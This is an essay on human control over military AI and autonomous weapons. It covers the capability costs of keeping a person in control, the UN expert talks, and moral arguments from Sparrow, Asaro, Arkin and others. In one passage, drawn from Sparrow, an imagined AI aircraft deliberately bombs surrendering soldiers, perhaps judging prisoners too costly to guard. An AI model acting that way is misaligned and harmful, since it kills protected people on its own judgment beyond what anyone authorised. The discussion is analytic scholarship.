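# Human control over military AI and the capability it gives up

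## What human control means and what it can cost

Human control over military AI is the principle that people should direct the use of force even where a machine could find and attack targets without them. Armed forces already own such machines, along with software that picks out targets for a person to approve. Both can work faster than their users and on more targets at once, so keeping a person in charge may mean giving up some speed, scale, reach or accuracy. This raises the moral questions of whether it is permissible to accept that loss when the lost capability might have saved lives, and whether human control is enough to make the use of such systems permissible.

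### Weapons, software and the loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It does not need sophisticated software, and the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) counts even purely mechanical devices. One example is the Harpy NG, a flying munition. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), it can patrol an assigned area for several hours, search for objects that match set parameters, and dive into what it finds.

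A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. For example, a program might search drone video, mark vehicles that resemble rocket launchers and list them by urgency for an officer, who accepts or rejects each one. The program doesn't carry out attacks, but it influences what the officer looks at.

The two can be hard to tell apart. In September 2026 a UN group of government experts described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that "capable" is a broad term. Read literally, it could cover a sensor or an analysis program that never fires anything but may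 feed data to a network that does.

Military writers describe a person's role by their place in a loop of finding, choosing and attacking targets. A person in the loop must approve an attack before it happens. A person on the loop watches the machine and can override it, as sailors can with the Phalanx gun, which detects and shoots at missiles coming towards their ship. When people are off the loop, nobody can intervene after launch, as with the Harpy if its crew cannot call it back. Being in the loop can involve different amounts of control. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whose five-level scale Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt, distinguishes between a person who does the whole search, one who chooses among a program's suggestions, and one who only approves or rejects a target the program has already selected.

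The laws of war bind attackers whatever form human control takes. Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to verify targets and reduce harm. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by UN experts, includes all three.

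### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group. The group wanted the UK government to require such control "over individual attacks", but as Wood notes, it said little at the time about what would satisfy the requirement. In 2016, Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff derived the requirement from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have meaningful control.

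From there they listed what control needs:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings;
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention afterwards;
- people who must answer for the result.

Meaningful human control is control by people who understand the system and situation well enough to direct the use of force and answer for it.

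Horowitz and Scharre, then both at a Washington think tank, set a lower standard. They ask for informed, conscious decisions by operators, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. They do not require that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch. Their standard draws on existing practice. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have seconds to decide, but in their view still has meaningful control. Roff and Moyes do want a way to intervene, but for very fast systems they would let another machine do it. Even people who use the same phrase do not agree that a human must be able to halt an attack in progress.

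The US Department of Defense requires human judgment rather than control. Under its directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 edition calls for weapons that trained operators can readily understand, that show their status, and that have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Judgment is easier to provide than control, because a commander who studies the area, chooses the weapon and orders the launch has exercised judgment even if nobody can recall the weapon afterwards. The word "appropriate" also leaves the amount of judgment open, which American diplomats have defended by saying that no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context.

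Diplomats have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. The experts' drafts there came to use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that some states had found the older phrase too political, but sees no change in the underlying idea. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), likewise treats the substance as more important than the term.

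Under the new phrase, the amount of control required depends on the weapon and its surroundings, but it is unsettled when people must exercise that control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the talks asked delegates in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. The text that the experts adopted in September 2026 did not end the argument. It uses the words "control and human judgment", with "human" attached only to "judgment", although Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the experts to attach it to both nouns. The Greek delegate told a United Nations meeting that Greece preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one, because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. At the United Nations session of 4 September, Turkey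 stated for the record that it did not read the words as requiring constant direct control. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the treaty's review conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### Four ways control can limit capability

The cost of control is the military value, or the lives, lost because a person must decide, check or be able to intervene.

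Human control most obviously reduces capability by adding delay. People need time to look, understand and choose, and they may have none when a missile is closing on a ship. According to Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, Rupert Jones, a retired British major general, told a panel in London that command is a race in which the side that decides faster can gain the momentum, even if its decisions are imperfect. Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu went further and called keeping someone in the loop, as warfare speeds up, "a choice to lose". These are forecasts, and the capability lost to a human check today depends on the weapon and on whether the target will still be there after the delay.

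The number of targets one person can check sets another limit. Suppose a program proposes 300 targets an hour and a careful check takes five minutes. One officer can check twelve an hour, so the unit must use 25 officers, let most of the list go out of date, or check less carefully. An attacker can exploit the same limit by sending more missiles or drones at once than a crew can consider one by one. The US directive allows for this by permitting human-supervised weapons to defend ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they do not select people as targets.

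Someone who controls a weapon from far away needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, as drone crews in Ukraine have experienced. If the enemy jams the link, a weapon that must wait for approval cannot attack, and one that a person only supervises must either stop or continue unsupervised. This risk depends on distance. The crew of a Phalanx gun, for example, doesn't need a radio link because it is aboard the same ship as the gun.

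The effect of human error is harder to calculate. In an invented example, a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 950 are correct. A reviewer catches 30 of the 50 mistakes but also rejects 95 of the correct proposals. Wrong strikes fall from 50 to 20, and about three correct targets are lost for each wrong strike prevented. If the program improves until 990 of its proposals are correct, and the reviewer is exactly as good as before, the reviewer catches six of the ten mistakes and rejects 99 correct proposals. More than sixteen correct targets are then lost for each wrong strike prevented. In general, if the program errs in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly rejects a share *r* of the correct proposals, the number of correct targets lost per wrong strike prevented is *r*(1 − *e*) / (*ce*), which rises steeply as *e* shrinks.

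That arithmetic underlies Dear's claim at the same panel that, once a machine measurably outperforms people at applying the laws of war, it "becomes unethical not to delegate authority to the machine". The political theorist Elke Schwarz replied that the technology is not good enough for lethal uses, which amounts to saying that *e* is still large. The sum also leaves out how much worse it is to hit a family than to miss a launcher, which an error rate does not measure. The effect of human review also depends on what the reviewer may do. A reviewer who can only refuse strikes adds missed targets, and adds wrong strikes only if the check takes so long that the scene has changed, while one who can also order attacks on things the program passed over may add wrong strikes directly.

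### When control costs little or improves the result

Many attacks are not urgent. If planners have known about an ammunition depot for a week, an hour spent checking it delays nothing that matters. Even at high speed, supervision can take away little capability if the machine does not have to wait for its supervisor. Air-defence guns such as the Phalanx repeat a few fixed actions in places with few civilians, while a crew stands by to shut them down. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept such supervision in that setting but doubt that it would work for faster attacking weapons, where the person could end up watching the weapon make decisions with only an illusion of control.

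People can also exercise control early, by limiting the target type, area, duration and number of attacks before they release the weapon. Such limits need no radio link and cause no delay during the attack. Wood compares them to setting an office thermostat, which then runs the heating all day and remains under the control of whoever set it. The limits reduce the weapon's reach, since it must ignore a valuable target that appears outside the set area or does not fit the description. States and others disagree about how tight the limits should be. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time may be an ordinary bus again when the weapon strikes.

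Human control can also improve an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human the role of a fail-safe, to prevent a malfunction or a change in circumstances from leading to an attack on civilians. They again use the Harpy as an example. If civilians enter its patrol area after launch, the reasons that justified releasing it may no longer hold, and someone able to intervene could save them. Horowitz and Scharre add that a faulty autonomous weapon might strike many wrong targets before anyone noticed. Stopping it early would save lives and ammunition.

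All of this assumes that the person notices the fault. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, lowers *c* in the sum above. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that the bias gets worse when the person can only override the machine. If a reviewer approves everything, the review takes up time without preventing any wrong strikes.

### Permitted, required, sufficient

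Writers on human control often treat three separate claims as one. In the earlier example of the officer with the ranked list of rocket launchers, the checking could let a few launchers escape and later fire on a town.

The claim that control is permitted means that the officer's army did no wrong by keeping the check, even though people in the town died. The claim that control is required is stronger, because it means that the army would have done wrong by dropping the check, whereas an army might be free to keep it or drop it. The claim that control is sufficient means that the use of the software was permissible given the officer's approval. Without limits, that claim is false, because an officer can knowingly approve a massacre. The version worth debating is that human control resolves the objections specific to AI in war, so that an attack that would have been permissible with an ordinary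 weapon is also permissible with this software.

Horowitz and Scharre describe two views of why human control is required. Some see it as a means of obeying the existing laws of war. Others see it as a separate duty, which would rule out a weapon without meaningful human control even if the weapon could comply with every existing rule. Proof that machines distinguish soldiers from civilians better without human control would undermine the first case for requiring it. No test of accuracy can refute the second, which might rest, for instance, on the dignity of the people killed, so that dispute has to proceed by moral argument.

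Experiments and the record of war bear more directly on the other two claims. They can show how much time a check takes, how many targets are lost because of it and how many mistakes it stops. Anyone who says that this loss of time and targets is acceptable needs to know its size. They can also show whether people in the loop understand what they approve. If those people do not, that sort of control cannot be sufficient. The same evidence can help in studying the responsibility gap, where no person can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful harm. Records may show who knew what and who could have stepped in, though whether blame is then fair remains a moral judgment.

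Surveys show what the public and soldiers will accept, which matters for trust and recruitment, but a majority can be mistaken about what is right. Laws, directives and contracts establish what an armed force must do, to the extent that their wording is clear. A week after the experts adopted their text, Austria's delegate said at a meeting to prepare the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Russia's delegate also called human control important, and said each state should decide what form it takes.

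## Moral arguments for keeping human control even when it costs capability

If a machine would kill fewer civilians without a supervisor than with one, an army that keeps the supervisor needs a reason other than accuracy. Some philosophers argue that a person must be answerable for every death in war. Others argue that a machine cannot respect the people it kills or act for the right reasons. Still others value a person's freedom to hold fire.

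An invented case makes these arguments easier to compare. A commander plans to destroy a group of rocket launchers in a town. If an officer must approve each attack, the operation will kill twelve civilians, because the streets fill up during the checks. If the machine works alone, it will kill two. Either way, the operation destroys the launchers, kills the same enemy crews, and loses nobody on the commander's side. Keeping the officer means ten more civilian deaths. Real commanders never have such exact figures, but assuming them here shows how much each argument has to outweigh.

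### How strong a moral bar can be

An absolute bar forbids an act whatever the consequences. If human approval is an absolute requirement, the commander must keep the officer whether ten people die as a result or ten thousand. A bar with a threshold forbids the act until enough lives are at stake. A weaker objection is one consideration that the commander weighs against any gain, even a small one.

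If the threshold is fifty lives, saving ten does not justify removing the officer, even if the operation also ends sooner and uses less ammunition, because gains below the threshold do not count. Someone who instead weighs the gains against the value of human control might find ten lives enough, and a shorter operation could decide a close case. Critics can object that any threshold is arbitrary, since nothing obvious separates the forty-ninth life from the fiftieth. Defenders can reply that many sound moral rules have imprecise boundaries.

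In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for objections that would hold even if autonomous weapons achieved a just aim with the fewest deaths on every side. They take no position on whether such objections outweigh the lives saved, so an objection that passes their test could be weak or strong.

Any bar is hard to defend in the launcher case because the commander's own attack kills the ten. The commander therefore can't appeal to the difference between killing and failing to save, which is why many people think it wrong to kill one person to save five. If the officer's checks instead let some launchers escape, and the enemy then fired them at a town, the enemy would do the killing and the bar would be easier to defend.

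### Someone to answer for the dead

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. No sensor has failed and nobody has given a confusing order. Perhaps the machine has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Had a pilot done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asked whom they should charge instead and found nobody. Skerker and colleagues set out his argument in steps, which come down to these:

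1. It is wrong to wage war unless someone can justly bear moral responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. Neither the programmer nor the commander can justly bear responsibility for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.
3. The weapon cannot bear it either.
4. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
5. It is therefore wrong to wage war with autonomous weapons.

Sparrow gives two arguments for the first step. The first is that killing people when nobody can answer for it disrespects them by treating them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The second is practical: courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifiable culprits, so armies would behave worse. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, and his condition rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

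The second step depends on how independent the machine is. If the programmer has warned the army about the machine's limits, the army has accepted the risk, and a machine that learns from experience may do things that no programmer could predict. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer to blaming parents for what their grown children do. He argues that blaming the commander would also be unfair, even though commanders already answer for shells that land in the wrong place. A truly autonomous machine chooses its own targets, and orders influence that choice without determining it, so the commander would be blamed for something outside their control.

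Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. Sparrow thinks such a machine would be a person and would itself count as a soldier, so sending it to war would no longer spare soldiers' lives.

He finds the same gap with child soldiers. A child acts far more independently than any robot of 2007, so the officer in charge doesn't fully control what the child does, yet the child is too young to bear the blame. But the comparison also counts against him, because most people would blame an officer who armed a ten-year-old for the killings that followed, and the officer's lack of control would be one reason for that blame. Schieman argues more generally in *The Soldier's Share* that the existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons.

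Sparrow doesn't object to weapons that commanders cannot recall after release. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. He would probably say the same of the Harpy, whose users set its patrol area and the kind of target it looks for. The responsibility gap he describes arises with machines that form and revise their own goals, and even then, limits set before launch may narrow it.

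Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every action in a war. They propose a "blank check", by which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. One could object that volunteering to serve a murderer's sentence does not make anyone guilty of the murder, but Sparrow's own account of respect requires only that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible", and a volunteer does accept it. The relatives of those killed would get an explanation and the name of the person who accepted responsibility, even though no one would be guilty of the killing.

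There may be no responsibility gap in the launcher case. If the two civilians die as an unavoidable and proportionate side effect, nobody has done wrong, so nobody needs to take the blame. Purves and Jenkins have made a similar point that if a machine never made mistakes, it is hard to see why it would matter that nobody could answer for them. If the two deaths are wrongful, the commander must compare two deaths that nobody can answer for with twelve that the officer can answer for.

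Sparrow's conclusion reads as an absolute ban, because a necessary condition of just war can't be traded for other benefits. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, which rejects the argument, treats it as an objection that other reasons could outweigh. Sparrow's practical argument fits this weaker reading. Prosecutions matter largely because they deter atrocities, and a reason based on preventing deaths can be outweighed by other deaths. Only his argument about respect could support a ban that holds however many lives are at stake.

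The argument also applies to decision-support systems. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons that mark friend, foe and level of threat. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on the computer's classification, so if the classification is wrong, it may be unfair to blame the pilot. For autonomous weapons, Sparrow expected that requiring human approval of each attack would avoid the problem only in the short to medium term, because faster combat and vulnerable radio links would push armies to drop the requirement.

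### Respect for the person killed

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, begins with the right to life. In war, people may override that right only under limited conditions, and someone has to determine that the conditions hold, which Asaro argues takes judgment. For example, a civilian loses protection from attack by taking a direct part in hostilities. Under Red Cross guidance, the attacker must consider whether the civilian's act is likely to do enough harm, whether it would do so directly, and whether the civilian means to support one side against the other or, for instance, is carrying a rifle only to defend his family.

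Asaro then compares killing with a trial. A defendant has a right to have people consider whether a rule fits the circumstances, and a program that replaced the judge would violate that right even if it made fewer errors. He concludes that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill "in each and every case", and that no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement. Kahn (2022) calls this view "Prohibitionism". According to *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, some arguments of this type support particularly strict versions of meaningful human control. Under Asaro's argument, it would not be enough for a commander to study an area and then release a weapon to find targets there.

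Enemy soldiers, however, get nothing like a trial. Once a sniper recognises an enemy uniform, he may lawfully shoot the soldier wearing it, even if that soldier is eating breakfast. A crew shelling a map reference may have no idea who is there. Mines are worse, since nobody decides anything about the particular victim, and Asaro could consistently condemn them. Artillery is harder for him to explain. He could say the crew has at least judged that firing at that place and time is justified, but a commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a small area for ten minutes has made much the same judgment.

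Sparrow later reached a similar conclusion from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that enemies must treat each other as persons even while fighting. As Skerker and colleagues summarise it, a just killing requires a relationship in which the attacker acknowledges whatever makes the target liable to attack. On this view, nobody has that relationship with the person killed when a machine chooses the target. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, calls this difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory".

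Sparrow answers that the choice of weapon can itself be an insult, even if the machine is only a tool and the person who launches it does the killing. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead no pain, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. What expresses contempt depends partly on custom, and Sparrow cites surveys in which many people were hostile to killing by robots. Skerker and colleagues are unconvinced, pointing out that poison gas and napalm are considered evil in themselves because they cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do. An objection that rests on custom would also weaken if people got used to the weapons.

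Skerker and colleagues explain the insult differently. In their view, enemy soldiers may kill each other because each side's soldiers have given up their right against attack by the other's, but only to beings that can have duties in return. They argue that a machine cannot have such duties, because it has no projects or mortality of its own from which to understand the value of a life. Nor can a soldier pass the permission on to a machine, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm. The argument does not rule out rifles or guided missiles, since a person picks the target. One could object that the permission is already very impersonal, because soldiers have no say in who attacks them or how. Skerker and colleagues admit that one of them does not find death by robot more horrifying than death at the hands of a terrorist.

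Their account has an awkward result in the launcher case. The machine wrongs the rocket crews, who die in both versions, and avoiding that wrong means that ten civilians die. *Robots and Respect* instead argues that if an army could permissibly send soldiers but could expect to kill fewer civilians with autonomous weapons, sending the weapons is consistent with respect.

Asaro's prohibition is absolute, so he would keep the officer in control. He would fund research into helping people decide better, which might reduce the extra deaths in practice but would not save the ten people in a case where the numbers are fixed. Sparrow rejects the comparison of casualties itself. He argues that an army cannot excuse negligently killing two civilians by showing that other soldiers would have killed three, because it owed proper care to each person. This is a good answer to an army that compares itself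 with a worse one, but in this case a single commander chooses between killing two people and killing twelve, and owes care to all of them.

Dignity may also matter for the people who do the killing. *Crimes of dispassion* (2023) argues that autonomous weapons dehumanize their users as well as their targets. According to the paper, official authorization and routine already make killing easier, and the weapons erode moral restraint by amplifying both. If so, human control might prevent harm that appears over a whole war but not in the figures for a single attack, and evidence could in principle show how much. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* questions whether dehumanizing war would be bad if it reduced cruelty and pain. Amanda Sharkey (2018) advises critics not to rely only on dignity, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons compromise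 it too.

How much the moral requirement of respect restricts decision-support systems depends on what the person using them does. Sparrow asks that the attacker acknowledge whatever makes a target liable to attack, and an officer who examines a proposed target before deciding to attack it can do so. Asaro asks for more than this: the person must have training, information and time to deliberate, and must answer for the result. He describes a poorly trained person at a screen who has to verify a stream of targets and press a button, and who may be "no better than an automaton". He also considers it irresponsible to design a system that is likely to rush its users.

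### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines lack moral judgment however well they perform. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) reconstructs the first part of their case. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can write that judgment down as rules. People cannot do this, because following any set of rules mechanically will eventually seem wrong in some case, so a machine cannot exercise moral judgment. The blog post challenges the first premise on the grounds that a machine can learn from examples without anyone spelling out the principles. This objection has become stronger since 2015, because developers now build most advanced AI by training it on examples.

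The second part of their case would apply even to a machine that always found the right answer. People who kill in war ought to act for the right reasons, a requirement Skerker and colleagues trace to Augustine. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness. A machine with none of these may spare a child, but not because the child's life matters. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier. The fact that a few such people will always get into an army doesn't justify recruiting them in large numbers.

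But armies seldom check a soldier's motives. They train soldiers to follow rules and punish those who break them. A soldier who hates the enemy but fires only at lawful targets commits no crime. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped devise the argument, concede that it "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) therefore argues that such a machine is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reasons. Judged on reasons alone, human soldiers would be preferable only if they were ideal. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the argument unsound.

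Defenders can reply that motives matter even when nobody checks them, because they influence what soldiers do in situations that the rules don't cover. That is plausible, but this reply makes good motives valuable for their results, which a comparison of casualties already includes. When a machine performs better, the argument succeeds only if good motives are valuable in themselves.

Protecting that value could mean more mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgment, who picks a wrong target 20% of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgment but picks a wrong target 5% of the time. Over a hundred attacks, insisting on the soldier means fifteen more attacks on wrong targets. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser consider a machine's inability to act for the right reasons a strong objection, but one that other considerations can outweigh, for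 instance if machines made significantly fewer mistakes. They accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would in that respect be a moral improvement on an ordinary one, although only the smarter mine would choose whom to kill. They don't say how many fewer mistakes would outweigh the objection, but a fall from twelve civilian deaths to two looks like enough.

The objection does not apply directly to decision-support systems, because the person who approves an attack can have reasons for it, though those reasons may be weak. An officer who knows only that a program ranked a building highly is trusting the program, much as a gunner trusts whoever sent the coordinates. The gunner's trust seems acceptable because someone earlier in the process had a good reason to attack that place, but when the target comes from a ranked list, nobody earlier in the process may have had one.

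### The freedom to hold fire

In 2016, the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus pointed out that a person who may lawfully kill can still decide not to, an ability that accuracy figures leave out. George Orwell described making this choice in the Spanish Civil War. He had gone out to snipe at enemy soldiers when a half-dressed man jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because someone holding up his trousers no longer looked like an enemy.

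The argument starts from the claim that it is valuable for a person about to kill to be able to hold back out of mercy or doubt. Once released, a machine attacks whatever meets its criteria unless its makers provided for an exception. Handing attacks over to machines therefore loses something valuable even if every attack is lawful. A programmer could add a rule to spare half-dressed men, and it would save some lives, but nobody would have seen those men and decided not to kill them.

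Artillery crews can no longer refrain once they have fired either, but a shell lands soon after. A weapon that patrols for hours may encounter people who were nowhere near when its crew released it. The argument against a weapon therefore grows stronger as the time between the last human choice and the attack increases.

A soldier who can refuse to kill out of pity can also shoot a prisoner out of revenge, while a machine without emotions will do neither. If cruelty is more common than mercy, people on both sides may be safer if soldiers don't have that choice. One reply is to let a person veto the machine's proposed attacks but not order others. This keeps mercy possible and makes revenge harder. The veto can also do harm, since an officer who spares a rocket crew out of pity leaves it free to fire on somebody else. Character still matters when soldiers kill at a distance. Rebera and Wood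 (2025) argue that military virtues still play a crucial role in ethical decisions, citing the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine.

In the launcher case, twelve die even though the officer is free to refuse, so the numbers already include any civilians whom the officer's mercy would save. The same enemy crews die either way. The officer's freedom to refuse therefore spares nobody on balance in this operation, and it is hard to believe that the freedom itself is worth ten lives. The argument is stronger as one consideration among others, and it can justify a human check where the check sacrifices little.

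Decision-support systems preserve this freedom in principle, but Orwell held his fire because he could see the man holding up his trousers. An officer who sees only a coloured dot and a priority score has nothing in view that could prompt mercy, and ten seconds leaves no time for it. A system that shows video of the people in danger, and leaves time to watch it, keeps more of what Leveringhaus values than one that shows a list.

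### One attack or a whole war

Armies usually set a general rule for how much supervision to require and apply it to many attacks. If requiring an officer's supervision leads to ten more civilian deaths in each of 1,000 operations, the rule leads to 10,000 more deaths. Someone who would give up supervision only to prevent at least fifty deaths would keep the officer in each operation considered alone, but would drop the rule after adding up the deaths across the war. Applying the threshold to each attack can therefore allow enormous total losses, while applying it to the whole war means that even small average gains from removing the officer will add up to exceed almost any threshold. The problem doesn't arise for someone who weighs the lives saved against the killings done without human judgment, since both increase together.

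Sharkey recommends drawing on several types of objection, and objections that are each too weak to outweigh ten lives might outweigh them together. However, these four overlap too much for their weights to be simply added. Sparrow's demand for a responsible person rests partly on respect for the dead, so counting both in full counts the same concern twice. The arguments about responsibility and right reasons, and most versions of the one about respect, also depend on the assumption that the machine chooses the target in some sense that a shell does not. If an autonomous weapon is only a complicated tool, they all become much weaker. Leveringhaus's argument does not depend on that assumption, because nobody can reconsider when a weapon kills hours after its release, even if it is only a tool.

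## Moral arguments that giving up capability can be wrong

In the launcher case, ten civilians die because the commander keeps an officer in control. If nothing outweighs those deaths, keeping the officer in control is wrong. Some engineers and philosophers therefore argue that armies may have a duty to develop autonomous weapons, or even to use them. They assume that the machines perform well. Critics dispute that assumption and also object that comparing the number of lives lost leaves out other moral considerations.

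### Obeying the laws of war better than soldiers do

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that autonomous machines could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do because they would break the laws of war less often. A machine doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target when a frightened soldier might shoot first. It could carry better sensors than a person, combine information from many sources faster, and feel no anger. Arkin also expects machines to avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. According to research he cites, this was partly why the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A machine serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some of those crimes.

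Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the Surgeon General's office on American troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians, which supports Arkin's point about emotion.

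But beatings and broken property are weak evidence of how often soldiers attack the wrong target. The report also describes troops on the ground, and several of Arkin's reasons apply equally to remotely operated machines, which can wait before firing, carry better sensors and record crimes while their operators are in no danger. His remaining reasons, the machine's speed and its freedom from human bias and emotion, do count against a distant supervisor. Arkin's case is therefore stronger against using frightened soldiers on the ground than against having an officer supervise the machine.

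Arkin was convinced that machines could behave better than soldiers, but wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether his own project would succeed. He listed several unsolved problems, including telling combatants from civilians and turning treaties into rules that a machine can apply. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), the political scientist Frank Sauer judged that the technology could not yet improve compliance with the laws of war. He pointed out that battlefields supply little training data and that enemies will try to deceive the software, much as reflective tape on a stop sign can fool a self-driving car. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but so have the methods of deceiving it.

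Uncertainty about performance matters even when a machine is probably better. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 70% chance that an untried machine would kill five civilians in an operation and a 30% chance that it would kill thirty, while supervised weapons would kill ten. The machine would probably kill fewer people, but its expected toll is 12.5 deaths, so the commander should keep the supervised weapons. Every copy of a program also has the same faults, while Sauer notes that people are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

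### Sparing one's own side

A different argument concerns the soldiers whom human control puts in danger. In 2010 Bradley Strawser proposed a principle of unnecessary risk, quoted in Olsthoorn's *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022). Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The order must also not violate justice or make the world worse. Strawser concluded that an army acting justly must use drones instead of crewed aircraft wherever it can do so without losing much capability.

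The principle gives little reason to remove a drone's pilot, who may already be far from the fighting, in Nevada. It gives more reason to remove human control when that control puts people in danger, for example when a crew must stay close to the front to keep a radio link. But Strawser thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override the principle. He said in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* that "you need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible."

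In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), Erich Riesen thinks Strawser should have extended the principle to psychological and moral risk, meaning the danger of trauma and of becoming guilty of a wrongful killing. Drone pilots face both risks. Riesen argues that if an autonomous weapon obeys the laws of war as reliably as a weapon with a person in the loop, an army has a strong reason to use it, because fewer young people will have to make decisions that may haunt them.

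Riesen imagines either a single commander or a panel of eleven soldiers, civilians and ethicists voting on whether to bomb a house that contains three terrorists and three civilians. Even if both would make the same decision, he prefers the panel because it divides the guilt for a mistake. He compares guilt to pain: a hundred people feeling one unit of pain is better than one person feeling a hundred. Autonomous weapons would similarly spread the blame among designers, testers, regulators and senior officers.

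The comparison with pain is doubtful, since eleven people who vote for a wrongful killing may each be fully guilty of it. Reducing each person's share of guilt could also make people less careful. Riesen replies that a machine will not behave worse because it bears less responsibility, which is true of the machine but not of the people who decide when to release it. His argument about trauma is more convincing, but armies can also reduce trauma by giving crews more rest and better care. Because Riesen assumes that machines and supervised weapons perform equally well, the crews' welfare could decide a close case, but it would not justify removing a supervisor who prevents civilian deaths.

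### How much error people must tolerate

Even a good autonomous weapon will sometimes kill the wrong people. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) ask how many such deaths could be permissible, and compare the weapons to bridges. An engineer must build a bridge to a required standard, but no standard covers every conceivable flood. If an exceptional flood destroys a bridge that met the standard, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level, and argue that autonomous weapons can have one too. A weapon that attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants might be permissible to use if nobody could build a better one.

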